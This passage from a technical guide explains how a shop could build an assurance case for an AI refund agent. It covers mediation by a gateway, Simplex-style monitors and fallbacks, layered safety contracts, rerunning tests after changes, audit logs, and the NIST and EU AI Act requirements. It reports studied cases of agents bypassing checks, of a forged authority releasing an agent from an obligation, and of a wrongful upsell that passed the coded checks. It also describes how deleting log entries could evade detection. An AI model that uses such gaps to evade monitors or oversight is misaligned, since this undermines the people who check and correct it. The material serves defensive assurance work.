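| Working trusted computing base: gateway, database, approval service, operating system and clock | Tests, code review and security updates | A software flaw that lets a caller skip a check |

The gateway uses the log to add up earlier refunds. If someone deleted the entry for a 150-euro refund, a second refund of the same amount would go through without approval.

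Mediation and identity checks fail in practice. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which three tools could produce a restricted effect without passing the location check. In another experiment, a forged authority released an agent from an obligation.

Some doubt remains even if every assumption in the table holds. Staff may approve without reading, or two employees may collude. Someone may use a colleague's unlocked computer, and the gateway would accept the approval as valid. A customer could also place five orders of 190 euros each and claim refunds for all of them, which R1 as worded permits.

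This argument doesn't rely on the model or the prompt, so the shop can replace either without weakening it, as long as the change adds no tools or permissions.

### The weaker case for R5

The shop can claim with 95% confidence that, when the agent decides refunds alone, fewer than 1 in 1,000 tickets end in a refund the terms don't allow. The evidence is 2,995 test runs without such a refund, the code that rejects expired or excessive claims, and the bookkeeper's weekly sample of live tickets. The assurance case has to list the assumptions behind the test-run count as remaining doubts. The shop relies on the 200-euro limit per order for tickets written to deceive the agent.

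The people who judge the runs need to see the whole conversation, because a run can pass every coded check and still be wrong. In one of Huang's recordings, the agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer they had plenty left, and then sold them another gigabyte for two dollars. It had checked the usage, the price and the amount, as the rules required, but the sale would have been valid only if the customer had run out of data.

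A good outcome score can't replace this review. If at most a share *u* of runs end with the wrong outcome, and at most a share *b* end with the right outcome but break a rule on the way, then

Pr(breach) ≤ *u* + *b*.

A benchmark that checks only outcomes gives *u*. The shop still has to measure *b*.

### The Simplex architecture

Aircraft engineers use a pattern that lets an unverified component act without having to prove it correct. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in 2001 as the *Simplex architecture*, and according to *GURU* (2026), engineers have since applied it to flight control and spacecraft. It has three parts:

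- An advanced controller, such as a learned autopilot, flies the aircraft and may be too complex to verify.
- A simple controller performs worse, but engineers have verified that it keeps the aircraft safe within stated limits.
- A verified monitor hands control to the simple controller before the aircraft leaves those limits.

The monitor has to hand over while the simple controller still has enough height to recover. Suppose that controller needs up to 80 metres to pull out of a descent. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the aircraft can sink at 20 metres a second, the aircraft may lose 2 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to hand over as soon as it measures less than 82 metres, even though the autopilot might have recovered by itself.

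*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this switching from *shielding*, in which the monitor rejects or corrects single actions and the advanced controller stays in charge. At the refund desk, the gateway shields when it refuses a payment, and the harness switches when it passes the ticket to staff after three refusals.

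However, a monitor in front of an agent doesn't automatically provide Simplex's guarantee. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark that separates a model's proposals from the decision to accept them, disclaims that guarantee. One reason, according to *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), is that runtime shields usually keep continuous controllers within a formally defined safe region, whereas an agent proposes individual changes whose danger may lie in their meaning. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls the transfer to language models an open question.

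### When stopping is safe

The pattern also requires a safe fallback. For many agents, though not all, this is the state before the refused action.

| Agent's task | What happens if it stops halfway | What a safe fallback needs |
|---|---|---|
| Handling refund tickets | The ticket waits, and no money moves | Staff who take over before the deadline |
| Moving customer records to a new database | Some records may be missing or duplicated | Ordinary code that completes or reverses the move |
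| Deleting and recreating a live server environment | Customers have no service | A working copy, ready before the deletion |
| Passing on patients' alarms | Alarms go unanswered | A simple system that forwards every alarm at once |

The fallback must not depend on the agent or its model, since whatever made the agent fail could disable the fallback too. It also needs enough capacity to take over all the agent's work. If a faulty update made the refund agent fail on every ticket, staff would receive about 770 tickets a week, which at three minutes each is a full-time job for one person.

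A shop should test the fallback by stopping the agent after each of its possible actions. If the agent stops after the payment but before the confirmation email, whoever takes over must be able to see that the money has gone out, or Anna might receive it twice.

### Contracts between layers

Many systems have several imperfect safeguards, and their designers want one figure for the whole system. Bensalem and colleagues describe a care robot with separate layers for checking its plan, its surroundings and its movements. They propose connecting the layers with *assume-guarantee contracts*. Each layer guarantees a property with some probability if its assumption holds, and that guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. For example, the layer that checks the surroundings assumes that the plan visits only authorised rooms.

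If the three guarantees hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, then

Pr(safe) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2.

If each of the three layers holds 99% of the time, the system is safe at least 97% of the time, whether or not the failures are independent. The exact figure is the probability that the first layer holds, times the probability that the second holds when the first does, times the probability that the third holds when the first two do.

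The proposal also contains a tighter bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together:

Pr(safe) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2 + *p*₁₂ + *p*₁₃ + *p*₂₃,

where *p*₁₂ is the probability that layers 1 and 2 both fail, and so on. This bound is wrong when all three layers can fail at once. Suppose one weakness in a shared model makes all of them fail on the same 1% of runs. The true figure is 99%, but the formula gives 0.97 + 0.03, or 100%. It subtracts each of those runs three times and adds it back three times, so it counts them as safe. Adding only two of the three pairs gives a valid bound, here 99%.

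Bensalem and colleagues state that correlated failures make their bounds too conservative but still valid. This is true of the simple sum, but not of this version.

Even with the formula corrected, a sound guarantee would need several things that don't exist yet or that each user has to supply:

- **Valid estimates.** Each step of a run depends on earlier ones, so standard formulas for independent samples don't apply to steps. Bensalem and colleagues name statistical methods that tolerate such dependence, but nobody has extended them to layered agents.
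- **Combined confidence.** Three estimates that each have 95% confidence give only 85% confidence that all three are right.
- **Assumptions that stay true.** A layer's guarantee says nothing once its assumption fails. Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees to weaken gradually instead, but that requires a measure of how far one plan's meaning is from another's.
- **New estimates after a model update.** The structure of the contracts survives the update, but the probabilities don't.
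- **Coverage of messages between agents.** The proposal covers only single agents.

The refund desk can use a simpler version today. If the assumptions behind R1 hold, the chance of breaching R1 is zero, so the chance that a ticket breaches R1 or R5 is at most R5's bound of 1/1,000. Most of the work is then in checking those assumptions.

### What to rerun after a change

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes recording, for every piece of evidence, exactly what it depends on. If none of that has changed, the evidence still counts. If something has changed, someone has to repeat the test, and if nobody knows whether the evidence depends on the change, the shop should assume that it does. For the refund desk, this gives the following table:

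| Change | Case for R1 | Case for R5 | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, including a provider's update | Stands | Falls | The full test on new tickets |
| Prompt or refund terms | Stands | Falls | Review of the text, then the full test; new terms also need new judgements on old tickets |
| Tool added or altered | Complete mediation is in doubt | Falls if the agent can use the tool | The search for routes, an attempted breach on each route, and the R5 test |
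| Wider permission | Mediation, identities and log are in doubt | Falls | Attempts to pay, approve and edit records with the new permission, and the R5 test |
| Policy, such as a new limit | Correct policy is in doubt | Falls if the agent now decides different tickets | All combinations, the staff's scenarios, and the R5 test for affected tickets |
| New kinds of customers or products | Stands | Falls for the new tickets | A test on a sample that includes them |

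Under Huang's stricter approach, any change to the model, prompt, tools, permissions or environment creates a new system, and evidence about the old one doesn't automatically apply to it. In practice, the two approaches agree about R1. After a model update, the shop has to restate the argument for the new system, but this takes only minutes because every step still holds.

The procedure for a change is short:

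1. Compare the fingerprints of the model, prompt, tools, permissions and policy with those in the case. A provider that updates its model silently makes this step impossible.
2. Mark the evidence that has lapsed.
3. Fix the pass criteria before rerunning anything. Koch forbids relaxing them after a failure in the same round.
4. Until the new results are in, lower the limit for unapproved refunds to zero, so that staff decide every refund.
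5. Have someone sign the new version who can't edit the agent, the policy or the criteria. Koch counts a second model with a fresh prompt as a separate context, but not as a separate authority.

Koch's proposal comes with sample code and tests but no results from live use. It is a sensible way to organise evidence, but nobody has yet shown that it prevents failures.

### What the audit log records

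The bookkeeper can confirm R1 afterwards only if the log contains every fact that the gateway used. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, requires that an auditor can determine four things for each action: which rules applied, where the system checked them, what the result was and what the system did in response. For a refund, the log therefore needs:

- the ticket, the time, and the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy
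- the proposed call with its arguments, and everyone on the list of requesters
- each rule that applied, its result and the facts behind it, such as the running total and the approval number
- the response, including refusals
- the outcome that the bank reported

The decision and the outcome need separate entries. A payment can fail after the gateway has allowed it, and a lost connection can leave the outcome unknown.

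Besanson also built a program that compares a log with the written rules. Such a program needs a third verdict besides "obeyed" and "broken". The monitor in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) can return "inconclusive", and the shop should use that verdict whenever a log entry lacks the approval number.

A log's completeness can't be proved from the log alone, so the bookkeeper needs an outside record. The bank statement should match the log in both directions. If a payment has no log entry, something bypassed the gateway. If an entry has no payment, either a refund failed or someone invented the entry. For emails, the mail server's own list serves the same purpose.

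The shop should run four more tests on a copy of the system. The first is to send a thousand refunds from several programs at once and count the log entries, because Jing's log lost entries under that kind of load. The second is to switch off the logging service and confirm that the gateway stops paying. The third is to delete an entry from the middle of the log and check that the numbering shows the gap. The fourth is to delete the newest entry. This leaves no gap, so to detect it the shop has to regularly copy the latest entry number to a system that the log's administrators can't change.

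### What standards and law require

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is binding for US federal agencies but voluntary for a shop. Its fifth revision, from 2020, contains both of the old principles. Control AC-5 requires an organisation to document which duties must be split between different people and to set access rights accordingly. Control AC-6 requires least privilege for users "or processes acting on behalf of users", so its existing wording covers an agent. In August 2025, NIST proposed selections of these controls adapted to AI, including one for single agents and another for agents working together.

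The EU's AI Act has specific duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applications. A refund desk is probably not one of them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording:

- Article 9 requires tests before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so a developer can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results.
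- Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications. The article doesn't mention tampering or tests of completeness.
- Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, override it and stop it "in a safe state". Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on its output.

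Article 14 also applies a form of separation of duties to some systems that identify people from biometric data. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The amendment dates from 8 July 2026 and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, entered into force on 27 July. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* reports that only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Older documents may give August 2026 as the start date, as Kaptein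 and colleagues' March paper does.

Aviation has no finished standard for learned components either. DO-178C's coverage tests depend on code having branches, which a learned model lacks. *GURU* lists guidance from the European and US aviation authorities and a joint process standard that the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing. These documents place learned components in a development process with independent verification. The US authority's 2024 roadmap also distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in use. Even if an agent learns nothing itself, its provider's unannounced updates bring it close to the models that keep learning.

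### How a reviewer spots a weak case

A reviewer can start by crossing out every sentence about the prompt. If the claim no longer follows from what remains, the case relies on the model complying with its prompt. Kaptein and colleagues note that a prompt can't enforce compliance. The sentence "the agent is instructed to request approval" may support a risk claim if someone has measured how often the agent complies, but it can't support an exact claim.

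The reviewer should next check whether the case reports a high number of blocked actions but no figure for completed tasks, since Sah and colleagues found that the number of blocked actions is a poor guide to how many tasks are completed. If so, the reviewer should ask how many customers received a correct answer within the rules, and what happened to the others.

A reviewer can easily spot outdated test results if the assurance case lists the versions of the model, prompt and tools that were tested, because the reviewer can compare them with the versions in use. If the test report gives only a product name, the results may come from an earlier model, and the organization has to rerun the test or withdraw the claim.

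It is harder to notice when two pieces of evidence are not independent. Huang trained a warning monitor on the benchmark's own verdicts, so its agreement with the benchmark is not confirmation from a second source. The monitor flagged 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark had failed, but none of the 30 runs in which the agent restored a line against the rules, because the benchmark had missed that violation too. A reviewer should therefore ask where each check's definition of a correct run came from.
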